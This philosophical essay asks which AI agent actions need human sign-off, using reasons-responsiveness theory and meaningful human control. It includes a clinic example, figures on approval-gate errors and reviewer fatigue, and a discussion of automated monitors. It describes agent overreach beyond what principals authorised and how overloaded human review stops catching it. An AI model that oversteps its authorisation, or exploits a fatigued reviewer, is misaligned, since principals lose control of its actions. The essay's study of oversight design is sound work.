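# Reasons-responsiveness as a criterion for when AI agents need human sign-off

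## What does it mean to sign off on an AI agent's action?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, often many in a row. People and companies now use agents to send messages, spend money, change files and run code. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Sign-off is a person's approval of a specific action or plan, which the agent must have before going ahead. A busy agent does far more than anyone can approve, so a principal who wants sign-off needs a basis for choosing which actions require it. Most current rules are based on how risky an action is or whether anyone can undo it. The philosophy of responsibility suggests a different basis, which is whether the agent would refrain from the action if there were a good reason against it.

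### Agents, tools and delegation

An AI agent takes the next step itself, whereas a chatbot gives an answer and leaves the reader to decide what to do. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy paper from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a loop in which the model plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input.

An AI agent acts through tool calls. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) defines a tool as a callable function with a structured interface. The language model inside the agent only produces text. When that text names a function and fills in the details (place an order, this supplier, ten boxes), the program around the model runs the function and returns the result, which the model uses to generate its next step. An approval gate is a mechanism that stops the action between the request and its execution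 until a person or an automated check lets it through.

Suppose a small clinic has handed its purchasing and correspondence to an AI agent that can use the clinic's mailbox, a supplier's ordering site and the patient records. The practice manager used to do this work with ordinary software. When she pressed a button, the software sent a form to the supplier because a programmer had decided in advance what the button would do. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) write in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* that for most of the history of software engineering, "the system responded; it did not act". Now the manager states a goal, such as keeping the cupboards stocked and the inbox under control, and the agent chooses steps that nobody specified beforehand. Someone therefore has to specify what the agent may do, to what, and on whose authority.

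That sounds more like instructing an employee, and the comparison partly holds. Mateescu's *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* treats delegation as a relation between members of an organisation, in which the principal hands over discretion within limits, continues to supervise, and can take the authority back. All of this would apply to a new office assistant at the clinic.

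But an assistant learns many things that nobody tells her, such as that the senior doctor likes to answer complaints personally. Agents have been worse at this. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers in the summer of 2025, and one of them still told the agent to write in Python, which any colleague would have known to do. An assistant also works at roughly the pace of the people around her, and the clinic can ask her to explain her actions and discipline her if the explanation is poor. When an agent acts, the organisation remains accountable. Arora and colleagues call their specification for agents a "policy" rather than a "contract" because requirements alone cannot enforce mutual obligations.

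An agent's access can also exceed what anyone intended. The clinic's agent may have a password that lets it delete records, although nobody at the clinic meant it to. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends that tools separate what an agent's permissions technically cover from what the user intended. An agent's action is called overreach when it goes beyond what its principal authorised, whether or not it does harm.

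### Sign-off, notification, monitoring and audit

Suppose the agent proposes to reorder gloves. Under sign-off, no order reaches the supplier until the manager approves it. Under notification, the order goes out and she gets a message about it. Under live monitoring, she watches the agent's steps as they happen and can stop the agent. Under a later audit, she reviews the log at the end of the month. Sign-off is the only one of these arrangements in which the order does not go out if she does nothing.

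People often want one form of oversight without the others. A nurse in *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, an interview study, wanted notification. She said she would welcome a system that coordinated the next steps by itself, but would still want to know what it had done. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed set limits in advance, drafted plans with the agent and reviewed the finished work, but rarely watched it live. Approving a drafted plan also counts as sign-off, since it covers the planned steps before any of them happens.

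Medicine already distinguishes, with some care, between preparing an action for sign-off and taking it. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, separate systems that prepare an order, which a clinician must explicitly authorise for that case before release, from systems that may act within bounds without such authorisation. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, likewise treats drafting a set of orders for a clinician's approval and placing the orders as different levels of agency.

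Many of an agent's questions are not requests for sign-off. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists missing information, credentials and physical help among the things agents ask people for, alongside approval of irreversible actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed half a million completed turns of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It found that only 11% of the agent's stops were to get approval or confirmation. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches.

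A principal can settle much of this beforehand with standing rules that mark each kind of action as "allow", "ask" or "never". Only actions marked "ask" need sign-off. Anthropic's example is a user who always lets the agent read a calendar but wants to approve each invitation it sends. Arora and colleagues apply the same three levels to an agent that coordinates hospital discharges. It may read the patient's chart and compare medication lists unsupervised, it drafts discharge instructions for a clinician, and it may never sign a discharge order.

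### Two ways a gate can fail

An approval gate can require sign-off when review adds nothing, or allow a mistake that a person would have stopped. Reducing one of these errors usually means accepting more of the other. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that confirming every action can destroy the value of delegating, while an agent that never stops for confirmation will sooner or later do something its principal would have refused.

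The errors are not equally serious. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, calls them false alarms and misses, and assigns them penalties for a coding agent: 1 for stopping a safe action, 5 for letting through one that needed approval, and 50 for letting through one that should never have run. If an action is either safe or in the last category, asking carries a penalty of 1 in both cases, while letting it run carries an expected penalty of 50 times the chance that it is disastrous. Asking is therefore better once that chance exceeds one in fifty. Turan chose these penalties rather than measuring them, but any large gap between them would similarly lead a gate to ask about many harmless actions.

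The calculation also assumes that the person catches the disaster whenever she is asked to approve it. If the clinic's manager would approve a ruinous letter as readily as a routine one, asking her prevents nothing. So whether a request was worth making depends on the approver as well as on the action. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, but that figure alone doesn't show how many of the approvals came from people who had looked at the request.

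### More actions than anyone can read

Suppose the clinic's agent takes 400 actions a day, counting every message it opens and every stock level it checks. Comparing a draft letter with a patient's history could easily take the manager three minutes, and at that rate reviewing all 400 actions would take 20 hours. If she did nothing else for an eight-hour day, she would have 72 seconds per action. If she can spare only one hour, she can spend nine seconds on each action, or review 20 properly and leave 380 unreviewed.

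Leaving out the actions that only read something shortens the review, but if a quarter of the 400 actions change anything outside the agent, reviewing those still takes five hours. The manager also has her own job to do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes this point about agent users in general, who must grant permissions, check the agent's choices and foresee the consequences while they are trying to get something done.

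An automated check could pick out the suspicious cases for the manager. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calculates that a check that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions raises ten thousand false alarms per million. At the clinic, that comes to a bearable four or so a day. But if only one action in a thousand is a real mistake, a mistake turns up every two and a half days. Even if the check catches every mistake, the manager sees ten false alarms for each one and will learn, correctly, that most flags are false.

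Turan argues that a gate that sends its reviewer five actions a day can be safer than one that sends five hundred. In his simulation, the reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews and gets steadily worse after that. Sending the reviewer every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 42% when the gate sent only 64% of actions. No people took part, and the result follows from the fatigue Turan built in, but it shows how more review could reduce safety if real reviewers tire similarly.

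The problem is worse in some deployments than in others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Someone can read ten steps, at least if the tasks do not come too fast. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng, Najt and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at the other extreme, in which 1,000 agents spent 28.7 hours on a mathematical proof with no researcher steering them. An automated classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and requiring a person to approve each one would have made the experiment unworkable.

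### Four actions at the clinic

One morning the clinic's agent proposes four actions.

| Proposed action | Cost to the clinic | Can the clinic undo it? | Judgement needed | Who might demand an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder ten boxes of gloves | About $90 | Yes, by returning them | Very little | The clinic's owners, at most |
| Reply to a patient's complaint about the receptionist | None | No | A great deal | The patient and the receptionist |
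| Delete the records of patients not seen for ten years | None | Only from a backup | Some, if there are exceptions | Former patients, a regulator |
| Send a patient's file to an insurer | None | No | Some, over how much to send | The patient |

Which of these actions should wait for a person depends on the criterion. Judged by cost, only the glove order should wait, although few people would worry about it. Judged by reversibility, the gloves can go ahead, but the letter and the file should wait, and perhaps the deletion, depending on the backup. If the need for judgement matters most, the complaint should wait, because the clinic has to decide what to concede and how to be fair to its receptionist. If the concern is who must answer for the action afterwards, the patient's file comes first, because a patient who asks why an insurer has her history will not accept "the software sent it" as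 an answer.

Combining the grounds does not settle when an agent should ask for sign-off. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical combined rule, under which the agent asks when its chance of success falls below a threshold, when the action is irreversible, or when it costs more than a set limit. The book counts emails, deletions and purchases as irreversible, so all four actions wait, along with nearly everything else this agent does that has any effect. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that only 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls from late 2025 and early 2026 appeared irreversible, but close to half of all the calls were software engineering. An agent that handles correspondence would probably trigger the rule much more often, because Anthropic's own example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, and such an agent sends those all day.

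People also disagree when someone asks them directly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote standing rules for an agent in a simulated working day. For actions that used private data, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask", 10 chose "never" and 2 chose "allow". Every such action in the simulation was overreach, so "never" would have blocked all of them without blocking anything the participants needed.

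The table leaves out some facts. The gloves are latex, and the nurse emailed yesterday to say she has developed an allergy to it. One of the old records belongs to a man whose lawyer has just written to the clinic. The insurer asked about a single visit in March, but the file goes back fifteen years. Each of these facts is a sufficient reason against the proposed action, meaning a reason strong enough that, all things considered, the action should not be taken. The nurse's allergy does not change the price of the gloves or how easily they can be returned.

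### Where a reason against could take hold

Reasons-responsiveness is the capacity to recognise reasons and act on them, an idea best known from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility. At the clinic, the agent, the approver or the arrangement as a whole could have this capacity. The agent is responsive if it would notice the nurse's email and drop the latex order. The approver is responsive if the manager would see the problem with that order and refuse it. The arrangement as a whole is responsive if the agent, the manager, an automated check or some combination of them would stop the order.

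Answerability, which means being open to a legitimate demand for one's reasons for acting, is a separate ground for human sign-off. Even if an agent trimmed a patient's file to the March visit and chose every page correctly, the patient could still want someone at the clinic who can tell her why it was sent.

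## What is it to be responsive to reasons?

In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of *Responsibility and Control*, Fischer and Ravizza (1998) ask how responsive to reasons a person must be to be morally responsible for an action. Their answer is meant to hold even if determinism is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature settle everything that happens, including every choice. They therefore require what they call guidance control, rather than the ability to have acted differently. A person has guidance control when the action comes from a mechanism that is the person's own and that responds to reasons to a suitable degree.

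### The mechanism that produces the action

In this account, a mechanism is the process in the person that actually brings about the action. Suppose a clerk, rather than an AI agent, handles the insurer's request about the March visit. He reads it, opens the patient's record, attaches all fifteen years of it and presses send. The mechanism is his usual process of reading a request, looking at the record and deciding what to attach. If he had sent the file under hypnosis, the mechanism would have been different.

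Fischer asks whether the process that led to an action responds to reasons, rather than the simpler question of whether the person, here the clerk, could have responded to them. He changed the question because of a type of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004), Frank Zappa is playing the banjo because he feels like it. A benevolent demon called Jerry Garcia wants him to play, and will manipulate him into it if he shows any sign of stopping. He shows none, so the demon does nothing, and Zappa seems to be playing of his own free will. If Jimi Hendrix had walked in and asked him to switch to the guitar, the demon would have kept him playing the banjo. Without the demon, he would have switched. Fischer concluded that the process that actually led Zappa to play responds to reasons, even though Zappa could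 not have acted on Hendrix's request with the demon in the room.

### Recognising reasons and acting on them

Receptivity is the capacity to recognise that a fact counts for or against an action. Reactivity is the capacity to turn that recognition into a choice and then into behaviour. A person can have one without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* gives the imaginary case of Matilda, who is enjoying a dance so much that she keeps waltzing after hearing that her mother has been seriously injured, even though she admits she ought to stop.

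To test for either capacity, we hold the mechanism fixed, change the reasons, and ask what the person would then recognise and do. *A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini 2008) illustrates this with someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. She has at least some receptivity if, deciding in the same way, she would have recognised a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy the ticket. But if she would have recognised $5 million as too much and seen nothing wrong with $6 million, it would be hard to believe that she understood what a price was.

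For this reason Fischer and Ravizza require regular receptivity. There must be possible situations in which the same kind of mechanism operates and the person recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise. Those situations must form an understandable pattern that the person could explain in an imagined interview afterwards, and at least some of the reasons must be moral. The requirement for reactivity is much weaker. There need only be one possible situation in which the person recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason.

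Here is how the clerk might behave if he handled every request in his usual way and only the facts changed.

| Facts of the request | Does he see a reason not to send the whole file? | What does he do? |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has withdrawn her consent | Yes | Holds it back |
| The file belongs to another patient with the same name | Yes | Holds it back |
| The insurer asked about one visit, and the file covers fifteen years | Yes, but trimming it would take twenty minutes | Sends it |
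| The file includes a psychiatrist's letters, which the insurer did not ask for | Yes, but removing them would also take time | Sends it |
| A relative's test results are in the file by mistake | No, because he does not read every page | Sends it |

The request he actually received was about one visit. He meets both conditions. What he recognises follows an understandable pattern, because a man who does not read every page would miss a misfiled test result. It would not follow one if he thought ten unnecessary years too many to send but fifteen acceptable. For reactivity, the withdrawn consent is enough by itself. So if the mechanism is his own, and he knew what he was doing, the patient can hold him responsible for sending fifteen years of her history.

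### Why one reaction is enough

Fischer and Ravizza arrived at this uneven standard by rejecting two simpler ones. Strong responsiveness would require the clerk to recognise and act on a sufficient reason whenever there was one. That standard would excuse him and everyone else who knowingly does wrong, because they all saw a reason against what they did and ignored it.

Weak responsiveness requires only one possible situation in which an agent recognises a sufficient reason and acts on it, however he behaves in others. A clerk who would respect a withdrawal of consent if it arrived on blue paper, but would respect no other objection, would pass. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* describes a shoplifter who also meets the weak standard, although intuitively that is not enough to make him responsible. Fischer and Ravizza call this the "problem of strange patterns". They settled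 on moderate responsiveness, which combines regular receptivity with weak reactivity.

The test for recognition is strict because a person may not understand what he is doing to other people if nobody can make sense of which reasons he recognises and which he doesn't. The test for action is lenient because people blame someone who understands what he is doing and acts badly anyway. Fischer and Ravizza also hold that reactivity is "all of a piece", so that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any of them. If they are right, the clerk's response to withdrawn consent shows that he could have acted on the reason he ignored.

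Determinism is another reason for a low threshold. If it is true, then given the same past, the clerk would always have sent the file. An account that required him to react to the same reason in the same circumstances would therefore excuse him. Fischer and Ravizza look instead at how he would have reacted to different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the irony, which Michael McKenna and Paul Russell have both pointed out, that the evidence of his control then comes from reasons other than the one people blame him for ignoring. The threshold has to be low so that people can be blamed for ignoring reasons they recognized. An AI agent that would cancel one order for one good reason would meet the reactivity requirement.

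### Making the mechanism one's own

A mechanism can respond to reasons without belonging to the person, for instance if somebody installed it by brain surgery. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require that the person has taken responsibility for the mechanism, which normally happens through a moral upbringing. Fischer (2006) restates their three conditions for taking responsibility in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*. The clerk must see that his choices have effects in the world, for example that his choice of attachments determines what the insurer will read. He must accept that he is a fair target for attitudes such as resentment and respect because of how he makes those choices. And he must base this view of himself appropriately on the evidence, which rules out brainwashing.

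The requirement that the clerk accept being a fair target is hard to defend. Alfred Mele imagined Phil, who decides after long reflection that nobody is morally responsible for anything. Phil still cares about other people and acts accordingly, but on this account he is no longer responsible for what he does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *State of the Art* observes that people often hold a refusal to take responsibility against someone. Fischer was willing to consider dropping the requirement. Ownership would then require only that the clerk know, on good evidence, that his choices make a difference.

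### The man who would leave home only for a fire

Mele objects to weak reactivity with the case of Fred, whose fear of going outside is so strong that he has not left his house in ten years and has just missed his daughter's wedding. Fred is even more afraid of fire. If the house had been burning that day, he would have left it and gone to the wedding. That is one possible situation in which he reacts to a sufficient reason, so on this account he is responsible for staying at home. Mele doubts that he is, because Fred did not bring the phobia on himself and only something as frightening as a fire would make him leave.

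Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, accept that Fred is responsible but deny that he is therefore to blame, since a person can be responsible for something morally neutral. They are not inclined to blame him, but they still distinguish him from people who have no control at all, such as someone with a literally irresistible urge or someone whose brain another person is manipulating. They suggest that a theory of blame could consider how drastic an incentive would be needed to move him.

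The reply works, but it leaves the reactivity test with only a small role. The test distinguishes Fred from a puppet but not from a man who skipped the wedding to watch football, so the theory of blame has to explain that difference. By 2006, Fischer was open to a stricter condition that used what he called "spheres of responsiveness", in which a reaction in an outer sphere, such as Fred's to a fire, might not count. He did not say where the boundary would fall.

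*Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* argues that responsibility requires "regular reasons-responsiveness", which involves much more control than Fischer and Ravizza demand. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) uses psychopathy to argue that reactivity has at least two subsystems. If so, reacting to one kind of reason does not prove that an agent can react to another.

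### A reason the person cannot see

Receptivity can have gaps too. Todd and Tognazzini imagine Tony, who slaps someone to amuse a friend. Tony can recognise anybody else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably he cannot recognise this victim's. His mechanism appears to be regularly receptive, since Fischer and Ravizza allow for some mistakes, and it is reactive, since he would refrain from slapping another person, Jessica. The account therefore holds him responsible for ignoring a reason he had no capacity to recognise. Calling his pattern of recognition unintelligible does not help, because then he would not be responsible for slapping Jessica either, even though he knows he shouldn't.

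Todd and Tognazzini propose a further condition, that the same mechanism must be able to recognise the actual reason against the action. They also show that the problem returns if Tony is blind to a whole type of reason, which seems the more likely failure in an office. The clerk might notice every problem with consent or identity but not know that releasing a file can harm other people whose details are in it. The fact that he notices consent problems would then be no evidence that he could see why the relative's test results should stay at the clinic.

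### What stays fixed when the reasons change

All these tests hold the mechanism fixed, but Fischer and Ravizza offer no general rule for when two decisions come from the same mechanism. This matters in their example of Brown, who is addicted to a drug called Plezu and would resist it only for a very strong reason. They say that if such a reason gave him "considerably more energy or focus", a different mechanism would be at work, so his resistance would not be evidence about the usual one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McKenna objected in 2001 that there is no basis for preferring this to the simpler description that a single mechanism reacts only to strong reasons. Fischer and Ravizza cannot accept the simpler description, because they hold that a mechanism able to react to one sufficient reason to do otherwise can react to any.

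Their treatment of Brown is also hard to reconcile with their treatment of Fred. The fire in Fred's house presumably gives him plenty of energy and focus, yet they count his escape as evidence about the mechanism that normally keeps him indoors.

Ishtiyaque Haji proposes that for a mechanism to count as the same, the desire that leads directly to the action, whatever gives that desire its strength, and the person's scheme of values must all stay the same. On this view, a severe addict acts from a different sort of mechanism from other people, and it reacts to too few reasons for him to count as acting freely. Fischer and Ravizza could adopt this proposal without giving up much, but it would not settle every case at the clinic. For example, if the clerk reads requests carefully at nine in the morning and skims them at ten to six, it is unclear whether he is acting from one mechanism or two.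 The answer determines whether his good decisions in the morning are evidence about the evening.

McKenna argued in a 2013 essay that responsiveness belongs to agents rather than mechanisms. The idea is appealing because it is the clerk, not a process inside him, who notices that the patient has withdrawn her consent. It would also remove the need to count mechanisms. The banjo player is a problem for this view because he cannot act on Hendrix's request while the demon is there. A defender could reply that Zappa still has the capacity and the demon only stands ready to block its exercise, just as a swimmer does not forget how to swim when someone ties her hands.

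That reply is plausible, but it brings back some of the original difficulty, because we still have to say which of Zappa's features stay the same once the demon is gone. Carolina Sartorio avoids mechanisms in another way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that an action's actual causes include the absence of reasons against it, so that Zappa plays partly because Hendrix did not ask him to stop.

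### From one possible case to the usual case

These disputes are about whether other people can hold the clerk responsible, and for that purpose one possible reaction may be enough. But if the practice manager wants to rely on him as the last check before a file leaves the clinic, she needs to know how often he would stop the files that actually reach him and shouldn't be sent. Fischer acknowledges in a footnote that someone who can react to any reason may find it very difficult to do so in a particular context.

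Suppose the clinic receives 1,000 requests a year, and in 40 of them there is a sufficient reason not to send the file as it stands. Two clerks would each recognise the reason in 36 of those 40 cases. The first would act on it in 34 cases, but the second, who hates to keep insurers waiting, would act on it in only one. Both are regularly receptive and at least weakly reactive, so Fischer and Ravizza's account treats them alike, even though the first would wrongly send 6 files a year and the second 39.

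The share of bad files a clerk stops is the chance that he recognises a sufficient reason multiplied by the chance that he then acts on it. This is 36/40 × 34/36, or 85%, for the first clerk and 36/40 × 1/36, or 2.5%, for the second.

The share also depends on which reasons come up. A third clerk might stop every file that is about to go to the wrong insurer but only one in five of those that contain too much. If 10 of the 40 bad files are going to the wrong insurer and 30 contain too much, he stops 16 of them, or 40%. If 30 are going to the wrong insurer and 10 contain too much, he stops 32, or 80%, although he responds to each kind of problem just as he did before.

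Much of the philosophical account still helps in measuring these rates. The manager can hold the clerk's way of deciding fixed, vary the reasons and see whether his action changes. But her test cases now have to resemble the real ones in kind and proportion, and she has to keep his working conditions the same. If he will be skimming requests at ten to six, she should test him while he is skimming. She then doesn't have to decide whether skimming and careful reading are the same mechanism. She also needs to include requests with nothing wrong with them, because a clerk who refused everything would stop all 40 bad files and all 960 good ones, and would be no more responsive to reasons than a clerk who sent everything.

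The distinction between receptivity and reactivity helps the manager decide what to do about a poor result. The clerk who hates to keep insurers waiting already knows which files are wrong, so more information would not help him, but permission to reply late might. The requirement of an understandable pattern also matters here, because the manager cannot test every possible reason and can generalise from the ones she has tested only if the clerk's successes and failures follow some pattern. Even then, as Tony's case suggests, an overall rate of 85% could conceal one type of reason that he misses every time, and missing that type might do the most harm.

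The idea that reactivity is all of a piece no longer holds when the question is how often an agent reacts to reasons. One reaction is almost no evidence of a rate, and even a long run of them is weaker evidence than it looks. If a clerk stops 20 bad files out of 20 in a test, his long-run miss rate could still be 14%, because a clerk who misses 14% would get a perfect score about one time in twenty. There is also no longer a natural line between having the capacity and lacking it. Whether catching 85% of bad files is good enough depends on how much harm the missed files would do, which Fischer and Ravizza were not trying to measure.

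The clerk's rate of stopping bad files also doesn't measure ownership, since it would be the same if a hypnotist had given him his habits. Nor does it measure blame. The clerk who stops 34 bad files out of 40 is still responsible for the two he knew were wrong and sent anyway, and the patients affected need not forgive him because of the 34 he stopped. A clerk with only nine seconds for each file might do much worse without being to blame for any of it.

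## Whose reasons should a delegated agent's conduct follow?

When the clinic hands insurers' requests to an AI agent, a single clerk no longer decides which pages to send. The agent picks the pages, an automated check may scan them, the manager may approve them, and a software company wrote the agent's initial instructions. Fischer and Ravizza's account covers only a process inside one person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, extended it by treating machines as part of the process through which people act. They ask whether the whole arrangement of people and machines responds to reasons, as Fischer and Ravizza ask of a person.

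The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Many governments agreed that people should keep control over the use of force, but nobody had defined that control in detail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person's presence is not enough. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on affects what happens next, but she lacks the information to decide anything. A manager who clicks "approve" on every request has about as much control as she does.

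Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, count the driver, the roads, the traffic laws and the institutions behind them as parts of a driving system, along with the vehicle. In the clinic, the system would include the agent, the manager, the approval gate, the records software and the rules on releasing files. Such a system is under meaningful human control only if it meets two conditions, tracking and tracing.

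### Tracking

Tracking requires the system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", so that its behaviour changes when those reasons change. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with temperature but not with humidity.

The test for tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a viewer steps away from a broadcast of a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal. Rain stops play while she is gone, and the broadcaster shows last year's final between the same two players. When she returns, she sees Federer about to win and concludes that he will be this year's champion. Later that day he does win. Her belief was true and she had good grounds for it, but she didn't know that he would be champion, because she would have believed the same thing if he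 had lost.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same test to what a system does. Take a fact that would be a sufficient reason against sending a file, such as the patient having withdrawn her consent. The clinic's system tracks that reason if both of these are true:

- If the patient had withdrawn her consent, the system, working as it does now, would not send the file.
- If she had not, and nothing else counted against sending it, the system would send the file.

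The second requirement rules out a system that never sends a file, like the clerk who refused everything. The test covers changes in what people have reason to do as well as changes in the facts. If the clinic promises its patients that psychiatrists' letters will stay in the building, the system has to start holding those letters back.

A system can have a good record while tracking the wrong thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies correctly because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. An agent at the clinic could hold back every bad file in a month's trial because all the bad requests happened to arrive on one insurer's old form.

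How reliably a system must pass the test depends on the setting. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would require a robot in healthcare to be more responsive to a person's distress than a robot in a shop would need to be.

### Tracing

Tracing requires that the system's behaviour lead back to at least one person among those who design, deploy or use it. She must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that other people may legitimately blame her for those effects. Similarly, people blame a drunk driver who could not control the car at the moment of the crash because he could have decided earlier not to drink.

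The tracing condition requires at least one person to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case where nobody does. The programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but think the weapon is better than it is. The same could easily happen at the clinic if the software company knows that the agent overlooks misfiled pages, while the manager is willing to answer for its mistakes but believes that it reads everything. Telling her about the misfiled pages would do more to fix this than having her sign each file.

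### Proximal and distal reasons

Neither condition specifies which reasons the system should track. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio order reasons by how close they are to the act. For example, a car steers right because its driver intends to leave the motorway. She is going home, and she wants to be there early so that she can sleep well and do her job well the next day. Her intention to turn off is a proximal reason, close to a single act. Her plan for the evening and her commitment to her work are distal reasons, which explain many acts.

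A self-driving car can respond well to proximal reasons and badly to distal ones. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes one that slows, merges and yields to pedestrians as it should, but does not follow its passenger's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. Each manoeuvre may be acceptable on its own, but someone who cared most about safety would have overtaken far fewer cars.

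Baum and colleagues argue that the problem is worse for AI agents because they take so many small steps. Their example is an agent that handles correspondence for the head of a research group. Over a week it declines several meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as the slot being taken. But the refusals fall mostly on her students, who tend to ask at short notice, and she regards supervising them as one of her main duties. Asking her to approve each refusal would probably not have helped, since each was reasonable on its own. Approving actions one at a time lets distal reasons influence what the agent does only if the approver can see the pattern across those actions.

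Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also suggest that the system should set aside any reason that conflicts with a more distal one, then respond to the most proximal reason that remains. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, recounts their example of Lucy, who asks to drive her automated car herself. The car hands over control but takes it back when she fails to slow down for an obstruction, because her safety is the more distal reason.

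The rule that more distal reasons override more proximal ones is too simple for an office. Suppose the clinic aims to answer every complaint within two days, but the manager wants to hold one reply back because the patient's husband died that morning. Her wish to wait is more proximal than the clinic's plan and conflicts with it, yet it should win. Kindness, a still more distal reason, could justify waiting, but somebody would then have to judge which distal reason matters more, and the order of distance doesn't help with that. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a system should track.

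### What moves the principal and what counts in favour

Much of this literature uses "reasons" loosely, for a person's intentions, plans and goals. Herman Veluwenkamp (2022) objects that this confuses motivating reasons with normative ones. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, whereas a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting, whether or not anyone has noticed it. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one. Either kind of reason can be proximal or distal.

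Veluwenkamp argues that tracking has to concern normative reasons. The tracking condition owes much of its appeal to theories of individual responsibility, such as Fischer and Ravizza's, which are meant to explain why someone like a severe addict lacks control. The addict responds to her own motives, since she wants the drug and takes it, but she cannot respond to the facts that count in favour of stopping. If responding to one's own motives were enough for control, she would have as much control as anyone.

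At the clinic, the manager may want a file sent by noon because she believes the insurer is entitled to all of it. An agent that just carries out her wish is acting on her reasons. But the insurer asked about only one visit, which is a reason not to send the whole file, even if she has not read the request. Her approval shows that she wanted the file sent. It is also evidence that there was no reason against sending it, but only if she would have refused had there been one.

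Veluwenkamp's reading also reverses one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's verdicts. They imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and deliberately uses it for an unlawful attack. They count the weapon as under meaningful human control because it responds to her reasons, even though those reasons are bad. She is to blame on either reading, but if tracking concerns normative reasons, the weapon fails the tracking condition because it would attack regardless of the law and the victims' interests.

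Kozlovski doubts that a system should always ignore motives that lack good reasons behind them. If a gambling addict tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino to gamble his child's college fund, his decision is terrible, but it isn't clear that the car should refuse. One remedy is what Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call a moral operational design domain, an explicit boundary around what a system should do as well as what it can do. Kozlovski suggests that such a boundary could keep the car from evaluating the passenger's choice of destination. Veluwenkamp could also reply that a person's right to run his own life is itself a normative reason for the car to go where he asks. That seems right, and it means that an agent can respond to a reason without overruling anyone. The clinic's agent can point out that the insurer asked about one visit and still leave the decision to the manager.

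### Reasons that hold for everyone

Some normative reasons are agent-relative, such as a woman's reason to visit someone because that person is her mother. Others are agent-neutral and hold for anyone who could act on them. According to classical utilitarianism, all moral reasons are agent-neutral, because everybody has the same reason to bring about the most happiness.

Some defenders of meaningful human control have hoped that tracking would show who is responsible. On their view, if a car follows the driver's reasons, the driver controls it and answers for what it does. Veluwenkamp points out that this cannot work if the reasons are agent-neutral. The patient's interest in privacy would be as much a reason for the software company as for the manager, so an agent that protected it would be following the company's reasons as much as the manager's.

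He sees three options for defenders. They could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, but they would then have to reject many widely held moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, and give up the support of theories of individual responsibility. Or they could stop using tracking to assign responsibility and use tracing instead, which he finds most plausible.

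Baum and colleagues try to keep the link between tracking and responsibility. They argue that people delegate as holders of particular roles and that the reasons that come with a role belong to the person who holds it, so an agent that follows those reasons is following that person's reasons. For example, anyone might have grounds for keeping an unpublished manuscript confidential, but the head of a research group has to do so as a member of her institution, and she has to make time for certain students because she supervises them.

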